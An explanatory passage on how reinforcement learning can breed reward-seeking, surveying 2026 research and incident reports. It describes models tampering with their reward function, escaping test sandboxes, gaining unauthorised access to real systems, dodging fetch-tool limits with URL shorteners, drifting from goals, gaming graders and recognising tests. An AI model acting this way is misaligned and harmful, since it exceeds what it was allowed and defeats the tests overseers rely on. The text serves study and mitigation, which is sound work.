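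*Physics of RL* studies a toy mathematical model of this kind. There, reward-seeking can prevail even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it against several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

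It is still a prediction that this leads to reward-seeking in large training runs. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it compared earlier and later versions from one run without changing how varied the training was. Trying to do what the user wants also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders and users disagree about which work is acceptable.

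### What flawed training environments can do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of how such graders affect a model. The company trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. In simulated security exercises, the model tended to break out of its isolated test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

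The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. But it shows the effect of training on 80 environments that could all reward cheating. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix in the spring, it flagged just over 10% of environments, and some of those were just broken or misconfigured. Another language model also simulated the results of every tool call, so the exercises show what the model would attempt but not whether it could succeed.

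Anthropic ran the test after three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis is that the models were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

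In POMDP terms, one of these faults is in the agent's belief and the other is in its objective. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% probability that its target is real, then sees something 100 times as likely on a real network as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, that probability should rise to about 50%, but an agent that explains the evidence away stays near 1%. Even an agent that updates correctly still goes ahead if its objective does not penalise damaging a real system.

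Anthropic hypothesises that cheating in flawed training environments contributed to the incidents, but it has not established this. It also blames the misleading instructions and a fictional target with the same name as a real website.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a wider range of milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier security incidents,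 but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The limits on the fetch tool acted as a simple run-time check, and the agent found an action that the check allowed but its designers had not intended. Such checks are harder to make complete for an agent with a web browser than for a robot near a staircase, because a shield can cover every move the robot could make, but nobody can list everything the agent might do.

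The cases show what Claude did, but not that reinforcement learning caused it. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause because a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether the model got the data through a workaround or with permission, and gives no reward for stopping. But the web text used in the first stage of training also describes many such workarounds, and instructions may not say what is off limits. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the model before and after reinforcement learning, or train otherwise identical models with different graders.

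### Staying on task over a long run

An agent's earlier output becomes part of its later observations, so over a long task it can create its own distributional shift, like a car that drifts away from the recorded driving it learned from. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the context grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with the drift.

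These models date from 2024, and current agents handle much longer tasks, so the 100,000-token figure can't be used to estimate how long an agent can now stay on task. Arike and colleagues also compared finished models, which can't show whether reinforcement learning increased or reduced the drift.

### Stress-testing the grader

Flawed graders can teach a model to cheat, so developers can stress-test a grader before training. They can submit work that should fail, such as a program that passes the tests only by altering them, and check that the grader rejects it. They should also check that the grader accepts correct work, because if no honest solution can pass, the model can earn a reward only by cheating.

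Anthropic introduced a broad version of this check in April 2026. It froze its training environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and readmitted the flagged environments only after fixing them. The review still missed some faults, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects the work prevented worse incidents. Its experiment with 80 flawed environments supports this indirectly, but did not measure how much misbehaviour the review prevented.

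A stress test that finds no cheating can also miss rare cheats. If 300 independent attempts to cheat all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. In a training run with 100 million attempts, a cheat that succeeds once in a million would earn a reward about 100 times, and each success would make the model more likely to repeat it. A deliberate search for weaknesses finds more than random attempts do, as the attacks on Go programs showed, but the model keeps searching throughout training, so developers also have to watch for cheating during the run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

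Another remedy is to reward the behaviour that developers want. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. Training took 100 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts (51,200 attempts in total). GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, improved in subject areas outside its training and on separate alignment tests. It also got better at resisting prompts to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

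Higher scores on alignment tests are weak evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that recognises a test can give the answer it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they stated the grader's and users' preferences directly in a prompt. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between them as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Repeating their document experiment before and after training on good behaviour would show more clearly whether the training makes a model's honesty depend less on what the grader rewards.
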